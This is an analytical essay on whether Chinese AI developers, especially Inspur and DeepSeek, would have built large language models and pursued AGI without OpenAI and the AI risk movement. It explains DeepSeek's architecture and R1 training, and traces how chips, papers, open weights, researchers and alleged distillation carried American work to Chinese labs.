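He thinks GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing power than its rivals. He estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million and that all the project's computing, including experiments, cost about $49 million, though the total could have been from $15 million to $130 million. Google could easily have paid for that much computing.

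Cottier's own data complicate this explanation. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Google announced a chatbot called Meena that had taken 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. So Google was already willing to spend heavily on a language model, but it used the computing power to train a fairly small one, with 2.6 billion parameters, for a long time. OpenAI's choice to train a much larger model was more unusual than the amount it spent. It had scaling laws that favoured this choice, and people who expected a larger model to be able to do new things.

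Cottier also estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the later excitement caused this. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push. Because they wanted the models for AI safety research, DeepMind's work is poor evidence of what would have happened without the movement, even if that work would have gone ahead without GPT-3.

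An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper because of worries about AGI, though only for some months. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training the model in October 2019. If so, Chinese labs were further behind in building such models than the gap between publication dates suggests.

### Whether a Chinese lab would have gone first

Cottier did not estimate how much GPT-3 sped up Chinese labs. Yuan 1.0 appeared 17 months after GPT-3, so if OpenAI was 11 months early, Inspur was only about six months behind the date that the trend implied. Inspur took its goal and several of its settings from GPT-3, though, so without OpenAI it would have finished later, and China would have been more than six months behind. In the equation for the lag, China's gain from the risk-linked labs is clearly above zero here, but it might be a few months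 or several years.

Chinese labs' use of their chips suggests that they would have been slow to develop large language models on their own. Huawei and Peng Cheng Lab had 2,048 chips for PanGu-α, but they moved half to other experiments midway through training and stopped while the loss was still falling. Alibaba planned to train PLUG for 120 days on 128 A100 chips but stopped after 35. Ding and Xiao take both as signs of a shortage of computing power. They may equally be signs of the labs' priorities, because GPT-3 took 405 chip-years on V100s, or about ten weeks on 2,048 of them. China's largest technology companies could easily have obtained that much computing power, and American export controls on advanced chips did not begin until October 2022. If these labs would not commit enough computing power to finish a model after GPT-3 had shown that the approach worked, they were unlikely to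 have taken the larger risk of trying it before GPT-3.

American companies without OpenAI's convictions behaved similarly. Meta had plenty of chips and some of the world's best AI researchers, but it did not publish OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to reproduce GPT-3, until May 2022, seven months after Yuan 1.0. Nearly every other developer therefore shared most of China's lag behind OpenAI in this period, so being Chinese explains only part of that lag.

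The public record contains no Chinese model before GPT-3 that was approaching its size, and no Chinese researcher who argued for building a model that large. BAAI's first large model came seven months after GPT-3 and had 2.6 billion parameters. BAAI's stated interest in AGI makes a secret project conceivable, and one could change this picture. If OpenAI had not existed, Chinese labs would probably have followed Google. Google had T5 and Meena before GPT-3, and according to *LaMDA* (2022) it later trained a chatbot model with 13% more computing power than GPT-3. Google would very likely have reached GPT-3's scale before any Chinese company, perhaps one to three years later than OpenAI did.

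## DeepSeek and the pursuit of AGI without a risk motive, 2019 to 2026

Most developers of the large Chinese models of 2021 wanted a version of GPT-3 that worked well in Chinese. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, has aimed at AGI since it started in 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it with the profits of a hedge fund and gives curiosity as his reason. DeepSeek is probably the Chinese company that comes closest to showing that someone would have aimed at AGI without the AI risk movement.

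### High-Flyer's computers

Liang trained entirely in China. According to Fortune (2025), he earned a master's degree in communication engineering at Zhejiang University in 2010 and soon began writing AI programs to trade shares. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, started in 2015 and managed more than 100 billion yuan by 2021.

The fund was buying graphics chips (GPUs) long before it built language models. Liang described the purchases in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with Yu Lili for the Chinese business outlet Waves. High-Flyer had about 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Its first large cluster, Firefly I, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II, in 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan. No more than five companies in China had that many GPUs.

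Liang said a few chips would have been enough for trading and that the fund bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people who are eager to play. But his researchers were also looking for better ways to describe financial markets, so curiosity and business are hard to separate.

Liang said two events had influenced him. AlexNet, he said, was the great shock for people in the field in 2012, and GPT-3 made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing power. AlexNet owed nothing to the AI risk movement, so High-Flyer's first thousand GPUs are fair evidence that a rich Chinese enthusiast would have built up computing power for AI research without it. The tenfold increase with Firefly II came after GPT-3, which Liang said was part of the reason for it.

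At a third of their top speed, 10,000 A100s could do the arithmetic of GPT-3's training in about three and a half days. Yet High-Flyer released no large language model in 2021 or 2022. At the end of 2022, as ChatGPT became popular, it started hiring people to build one. It announced the project on 11 April 2023 and named the new company DeepSeek in May. Like Baidu five years earlier, High-Flyer had the means to build a very large model but did not do so until OpenAI had shown what one could be used for.

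### What Liang wanted in 2023 and 2024

Liang told Yu Lili that DeepSeek would "do AGI" and that language models were probably a necessary step. He suspected that human thought is largely putting language together, so a language model might produce humanlike intelligence, and he wanted to find out whether that was true. DeepSeek would also replicate GPT-4 and investigate what was still mysterious about it. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for any of this. Venture capitalists wanted their money back sooner than such research allowed, so Liang funded it through his own firm, High-Flyer, whereas DeepMind had needed Peter Thiel's backing to pursue an unfashionable goal.

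ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of Liang Wenfeng's July 2024 interview with Waves, his second, notes that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions neither safety nor the stakes for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". In the interview, Liang said AGI might take two, five or ten years.

By then he was also saying that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions, and that they treated scaling laws, like faster chips, as something that simply arrived from abroad. He thought the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, rather than the year or two that people often cited. He also thought Chinese companies had enough money to innovate but lacked confidence. When ChatGPT came out, investors and large companies decided the gap was too wide and turned to applications.

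The wish to stop following others is a different motive from curiosity. It depends on someone else being ahead, and in AI that was mainly OpenAI.

Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile from January 2025, reports that the two Waves interviews were the only ones Liang had given. His statements are open to question because he was competing for young researchers, who would rather hear about curiosity than profit. But the company behaved much as he described. It raised no outside money for three years, put little effort into consumer products, and gave its models away.

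Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to models learning less from the same data. He gave no measurements to support the estimate, and it leaves out the shortage of chips, which he called DeepSeek's real problem. That shortage made a more efficient design very valuable to the company.

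### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's best-known invention reduces the memory a language model needs to generate text. Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which pick up different patterns in the earlier text. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. The earlier keys and values never change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and each conversation needs its own, so it limits how many people a chip can serve at once.

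The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers and 128 heads in each layer. Every key and every value is a list of 128 numbers. An ordinary cache would therefore hold, for each token in each layer:

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

At two bytes per number, that comes to about 4 megabytes per token over the 61 layers, or 400 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. A top Nvidia chip of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory.

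The heads compute all their keys and values from the same description of the token, a list of 7,168 numbers called h, so there is a lot of overlap among them. Multi-head latent attention first compresses h into a list of 512 numbers, c. Each head i then gets its key and value from c:

c = Wh

kᵢ = Kᵢc

vᵢ = Vᵢc

W, Kᵢ and Vᵢ are tables of weights that the model learns in training, so it learns which information to keep. It stores only c and one extra key of 64 numbers, shared by all the heads, which records the token's position in the text. The cache now holds:

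512 + 64 = 576 numbers

That is about 70 kilobytes per token across all layers, or 7 gigabytes for the long text. The model doesn't have to rebuild the keys to use them, because comparing a query q with Kᵢc gives the same answer as comparing Kᵢᵀq with c. It can convert the query once and compare it directly with every c in the store.

The new cache is about 25 times smaller than that of an ordinary transformer of the same width, which would usually have 56 heads. Comparing it with an ordinary transformer that has 128 heads gives a figure of 57 times, which overstates the saving. Other developers had already shrunk their caches with a method from Google that makes groups of heads share keys and values. With this method, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs 516 kilobytes per token, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters needs 327.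 *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that sharing makes a model somewhat worse than ordinary attention does, while DeepSeek's method made it better.

Liang said that the idea for a new kind of attention came from a young researcher who had been summarising the existing kinds. DeepSeek formed a team around him, which spent months making the design work. DeepSeek first used it in DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, and Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. Baidu's deep learning group, by contrast, had mostly trained in American laboratories. DeepSeek was building on Google's transformer, but it did not learn this improvement from an American laboratory.

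### Many small experts

DeepSeek also changed the mixture-of-experts design that Alibaba had used in M6. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. In most of its layers, a router picks eight of 256 small experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token.

Small experts allow more combinations. If each group of eight were a single large expert, a layer would have 32 experts and use one per token, giving 32 ways to process each token. With 256 small experts and eight active, the amount of arithmetic is the same, but there are about 400 trillion possible sets. V3 can't use all of them, because DeepSeek limits how many machines the chosen experts may be spread over. The shared expert can learn the processing common to all tokens, so the others can specialise.

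The router gives each expert a score for the token and picks the eight highest. Without intervention, it tends to send most of the work to a few experts, and the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven work to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model perform worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the correction for experts that had too much work and raises it for those that had too little. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, and the original scores still determine how much each one contributes.

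By the formula used for GPT-3, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about ten times as much computation as training GPT-3. It would have taken 18 times as much again if every token had used all 671 billion of V3's parameters. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each of its 2,048 Nvidia chips. That figure excludes the research and experiments that came before the final training run. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V3 solved 61.6% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 49.0% for the largest Llama 3.1, which uses eleven times as many parameters per token.

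### R1 and OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that o1 did better the longer it trained and the longer it reasoned. It did not publish the method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights and a detailed account of the training. This was about four months after the o1 preview and less than seven weeks after the full version.

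Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with an experiment called R1-Zero. They gave the basic version of V3 problems with answers that a program could check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a programming task with tests. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was right, and a further one for marking off its reasoning from its answer. The researchers neither showed the model worked solutions nor judged its reasoning. They then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

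Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes every word of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, A is 0 for each and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the most useful problems are those the model sometimes solves.

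On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and after about step 8,000 it often wrote "wait" before going back over a calculation. The researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may explain part of this late change.

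R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the team first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of clear reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. They trained it again on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. All this cost about $294,000 in chip time, on top of the cost of V3. The table compares R1's results with those OpenAI reported for o1.

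| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

R1 and o1 were about equal in mathematics and programming, and o1 was better at science. R1's lead on AIME 2024, a mathematics test with only 30 problems, was less than a fifth of a problem.

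DeepSeek would very probably have tried something like R1 even without o1. It had published the algorithm it used to train R1 in early 2024, in work on mathematics. In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the o1 preview, Liang called mathematics and code natural testing grounds for AGI, because they are closed systems in which a program can check the answers and a model might teach itself. OpenAI's o1 then showed that the approach worked at large scale, which must have made it easier for DeepSeek to commit people and chips to it.

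Earlier work from the risk-linked labs also helped. DeepSeek's algorithm simplifies one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 by removing the second large network, which predicts rewards. Liang compared mathematics and code to Go, where DeepMind had shown that a program could improve by playing against itself. Guo and colleagues found that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They said they had not included these on purpose, but R1-Zero may have started with some knowledge of how OpenAI's models reason.

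### DeepSeek-V4

The 2026 model V4 can reason over much longer texts, taking in up to a million tokens at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two versions with this capacity. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and the smaller has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek trained the larger version on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about three times as much training compute as V3.

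V3's attention compresses the entry it stores for each token, and V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge short runs of tokens and then use only the merged entries that seem relevant. Others merge much longer runs, which leaves few enough entries to use them all. The model keeps the most recent tokens separate, since exact wording matters most there. With a million tokens in memory, V4 needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, and 27% of the arithmetic for each new token.

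V4 also changes the residual connection, the technique that Kaiming He and colleagues invented in Beijing. The network carries several copies of its input past each group of layers, instead of one, and mixes them as it goes. ByteDance researchers had proposed this, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, because repeated mixing can amplify the signal. DeepSeek therefore allows only mixtures in which no weight is negative and the weights in every row and column of the mixing matrix add up to 1. If two copies hold the values 10 and 20 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the new values are 13 and 17. The total is still 30, and neither new value can exceed the larger original value. By 2026 Chinese laboratories were improving one another's inventions as well as American ones.

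On standard reasoning tests, V4 did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and slightly worse than GPT-5.4, which DeepSeek took to mean that it was three to six months behind.

### The investor meeting of 2026

In 2026, Liang gave up his rule against outside funding. According to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, and a state AI fund 1 billion. In July, minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors appeared online.

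Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, and that Liang paused a second funding round partly out of frustration at online reports of what he had told investors. His reaction suggests the leak was at least partly genuine, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is accurate.

In the minutes, Liang describes AGI as the company's "main quest", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, and the dangers of AGI never come up. He does discuss AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which has worried the AI risk movement since its early days. In the translation by the consultancy Momentum Works, he says that DeepSeek builds models primarily for its own use, so that each one helps it develop the next faster. He expects this to make progress "non-linear" and sees it simply as the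 quickest way to AGI.

Money had become a bigger part of the plan. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had to survive as a company, that the government would not give him any money, and that selling access to its models could support it if research stalled. But he still put research first and expected AI to go beyond what people know. His example was AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol, which no human had seen before.

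DeepSeek does work on more ordinary kinds of safety. Guo and colleagues trained a separate model on 106,000 examples to recognise unsafe answers, and warned that R1's reasoning could make a plan for producing explosives more practical. They rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They worried about people misusing the model or removing its safeguards, but did not discuss losing control of it.

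### Whether Liang needed OpenAI

Liang clearly wanted to build AGI, and nothing suggests that he was afraid of it. His silence about the dangers would be weak evidence on its own, since neither Waves nor the investors seem to have asked about them. But he could have raised them in two long interviews, a mission statement and a four-hour meeting, and the way he spent his money was consistent with curiosity. The movement's warnings are very unlikely to have motivated him. AGI can therefore attract a founder and funding even when fear of it is not a motive.

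It is much less clear that Liang arrived at the goal of AGI independently of the risk-linked labs. Yu Lili writes that he was convinced as a student, around 2008, that AI would change the world. That belief is broader than a plan to build AGI, and she was writing in 2023, when it already seemed right. By then OpenAI had been openly trying to build AGI for years and had just released GPT-4, which Liang planned to replicate. AGI was an unusual ambition when Legg and Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010, and a founder's adopting it in 2023 doesn't show that anyone else would have done so in 2010.

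Without OpenAI, Liang would probably still have bought GPUs and hired young researchers to experiment with them. He would have needed another reason to train a large language model, and Google would probably have provided one, perhaps one to three years after GPT-3 actually appeared. The delay to DeepSeek could have been longer, because Google was slow to offer its chatbots to the public, and DeepSeek started hiring only when ChatGPT became popular.

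## How American work reached Chinese labs, 2022 to 2026

Like Liang Wenfeng, most Chinese chatbot developers followed ChatGPT's example and used American chips and papers. This diffusion, the spread of results, code, models, chips, people and expectations from one country's AI work to another's, is the main obstacle to using China as a control. But only part of it came from the risk-linked labs, and the rest came from organisations such as Google, Meta and Nvidia, which the AI risk movement had not helped. The comparison therefore depends on whose work the Chinese labs used.

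### ChatGPT and the rush of early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of two shocks from the United States to China's AI developers that autumn, the other being October's controls on chip exports. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, which had adopted its national AI plan five years earlier.

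Chinese companies reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. Baidu announced a chatbot in February 2023 and demonstrated it on 16 March, three and a half months after ChatGPT came out. SenseTime and Alibaba presented theirs in April. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, offered $50 million of his own money to start a Chinese OpenAI. By November, Robin Li of Baidu was complaining that China had 238 large models, up from 79 in June.

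Baidu and Alibaba already had teams that had trained very large models, so ChatGPT mainly gave them a reason to turn research into a product. It had a greater effect on new companies. Meinhardt and colleagues name six startups known in the industry as China's AI "tigers". Zhipu AI, now known abroad as Z.ai, was founded in 2019 and MiniMax in 2021. The founders of the other four, Moonshot AI, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI, all began building their companies in spring 2023. So some Chinese investors were willing to back language models before ChatGPT, but many more were afterwards.

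In this case, people in China learned only that a chatbot could work well enough to attract millions of users. They learned it immediately, and OpenAI could not have prevented that without withholding ChatGPT. The dates are firm, but they don't show how many of the founders would have started anyway. Google had built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not offer one to the general public until March 2023, in response to ChatGPT.

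### Papers and code

OpenAI had published the method behind ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in March 2022. Its paper described every stage, including the second network that learns to predict people's ratings, so any Chinese team with a large language model could follow it. A year later OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4, leaving the model's size, design and training method out of its report.

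Other American organisations kept publishing. Chinese developers used Google's transformer, Meta's programming tools and Nvidia's code for dividing a model among many chips. Alibaba trained its first Qwen models with FlashAttention, a Stanford program from 2022 that speeds up attention by moving less data between a chip's fast and slow memory. Published work is the best documented channel because researchers cite the papers and name the code they use.

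Chinese labs could adopt new American ideas within a couple of months. In December 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators described Muon, a new optimiser, in a blog post. By February 2025 Moonshot had adapted it for large language models and reported that Muon needed about half the computation of the usual optimiser. That July the company released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with its version of Muon.

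Papers and code can help a lab copy a result quickly, but the lab still has to do some of the expensive work itself. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives two examples of fast copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several labs had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They would not need so many experiments if they could just copy American methods.

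### Llama and the origins of Qwen

Open weights are a trained model's parameters, published for anyone to download and run. They can save a lab much more work than a paper can. Meta offered its Llama models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial uses. Many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

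Some Chinese developers used Llama as a base, taking Meta's trained weights and continuing the training. One project added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to Llama's vocabulary, which had contained only a few hundred Chinese characters, and trained the model further on Chinese text. Labs that used Llama as a template copied only its design and trained new weights from scratch.

Alibaba used Llama as a template for Qwen. The team, which included Junyang Lin of the earlier M6 project, released a model with 7 billion parameters in August 2023, less than six months after Llama, and one with 14 billion in September. It followed Llama's design with a few changes. It trained the larger model on 3 trillion tokens, which took:

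6 × 14 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 80% of the training compute of GPT-3. Llama therefore saved Alibaba design work and failed experiments, but very little arithmetic.

The startup 01.AI did the same with Yi, a 34-billion-parameter model released in November 2023. A developer noticed that Yi had Llama's design with two components renamed, and 01.AI agreed to restore the usual names. 01.AI had trained its own weights for Yi on 3.1 trillion tokens, with about twice the computation used to train GPT-3, although some people took the shared design to mean that Yi was a copy of Llama.

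Meta is not a risk-linked lab, but Llama drew on work from labs that are. Meta's researchers used DeepMind's finding that developers had been making models too large for their data. They also used the same two optimiser settings, 0.95 and 0.1, that had reached Huawei, Inspur and Baidu from GPT-3. Alibaba used 0.95 for Qwen too, and built Qwen's vocabulary by adding Chinese words to a list of about 100,000 tokens that OpenAI had published for its own models. Qwen's origins therefore include a good deal of OpenAI's work as well as Meta's.

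### Chips and export controls

Chinese labs trained nearly all their leading models of 2023 and 2024 on Nvidia chips. Nvidia makes these chips for anyone who can pay, and its lead in deep learning goes back to the graphics cards used to train AlexNet, so the supply did not depend on the AI risk movement.

In October 2022 the US government banned exports to China of chips that combined very fast arithmetic with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were almost as fast at arithmetic as its best chips but had slower links. A year later the government banned those too. DeepSeek bought H800s before the second ban and used them for V3 and R1. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites this as an example of Chinese developers adjusting to the controls. DeepSeek's engineers had to spend time writing software that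 worked around the slow links.

American policy later loosened. By September 2025, the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), officials have since January 2026 considered case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H800. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries or buy smuggled ones. Nobody outside the trade knows how many they get this way, so chips are harder to trace than papers or open weights.

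Huawei is the main domestic alternative. In April 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips and 13.2 trillion tokens:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This was about three times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, so a Chinese company can train a large model without Nvidia chips. Doing so is harder for a company that did not design the chips it uses. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips, failed repeatedly, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

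Huawei also makes too few chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total. Feith wants to preserve the export controls, so he has reason to stress the gap, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also complained of a shortage.

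Lack of money is also part of the shortage. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Their average is about nine times Alibaba's planned spending per year, and export controls can explain only some of the difference.

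The controls had some connection to the AI risk movement. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites WIRED reporting that traces them to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several of these officials had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine had no obvious motive to exaggerate the connection.

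The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American officials worried first, in 2021 and 2022, about anyone misusing advanced AI, and then about China in particular, including the possibility that it would reach AGI first. Other officials wanted to keep the chips from China's military, and Washington had already cut off Huawei for reasons unrelated to AGI, so some controls would probably have come anyway. But if the movement made them earlier or stricter, it slowed Chinese AI while OpenAI's example was speeding it up.

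### People

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh (Fortune, 2026), where he studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2019 he and several Google researchers published two well-known improvements to transformer language models. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon three decades earlier for work on speech recognition, and later ran Google's business in China. Both men got their American training at universities and companies whose founding had no link to the AI risk movement.

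Experienced people have also moved directly from American labs to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui, first author of Google's 2016 paper on neural translation, left Google DeepMind for ByteDance in early 2025. That December, Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. A researcher like Yao can bring knowledge that OpenAI has never published, such as which experiments failed, though outsiders can't easily tell what knowledge came with a particular hire.

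The movement of researchers between the two countries helps the United States at least as much as it helps China. Epoch AI notes that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

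Some Chinese labs no longer need researchers returning from overseas for most of their work. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. This fits Liang's statement that nobody on the DeepSeek-V2 team had come back from overseas. But researchers trained entirely in China still read Google's and OpenAI's papers, so American work continues to reach them.

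### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor distills their models in violation of the terms of service.

In February 2026 OpenAI complained to a US House committee about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, in a memo that Reuters saw and The News reported. Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its language model, Claude, more than 16 million times. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's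 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger figures.

| Company | When Anthropic made the accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | not given |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | not given |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | not given |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | nearly 29 million | April to June 2026 |
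| Alibaba | September 2026 | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

On these figures, DeepSeek's traffic on an average day in July was nearly six times the total that Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent Claude some of their own customers' requests as well as questions written for training, gave the customers Claude's answers, and kept some of the exchanges to train on.

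Labs that distill American models can switch to a new one quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic can count the requests that reach its servers, and says it linked them to particular companies through their technical details and, in some cases, information from other firms. It has a harder time observing what Alibaba or Moonshot did with the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it has not published evidence that would let outsiders check this. It also wants stricter export controls, and argues that distillation explains why Chinese labs have advanced despite the existing ones.

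The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported them, and Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang when they published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

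The Chinese government answered American accusations of distillation in the labs' place. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to make its new Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was common in both countries. CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, calls it the first direct government response. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that in September the ministry called a warning from several US agencies groundless and threatened countermeasures. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*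 (2026) quotes the same response alongside Anthropic's report, which came out a day later.

The public evidence about Kimi K3 is weaker than the evidence about distillation in general. Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*) noted that Kratsios had not backed up his claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mostly concerns Opus, an older and weaker family of models than Fable.

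Chinese labs very probably distil American models, since Google and xAI have made similar complaints. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress about those complaints in April, and also said that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. DeepSeek's own paper doesn't establish that, because it describes OpenAI's text as entering the training data by accident, along with ordinary web pages.

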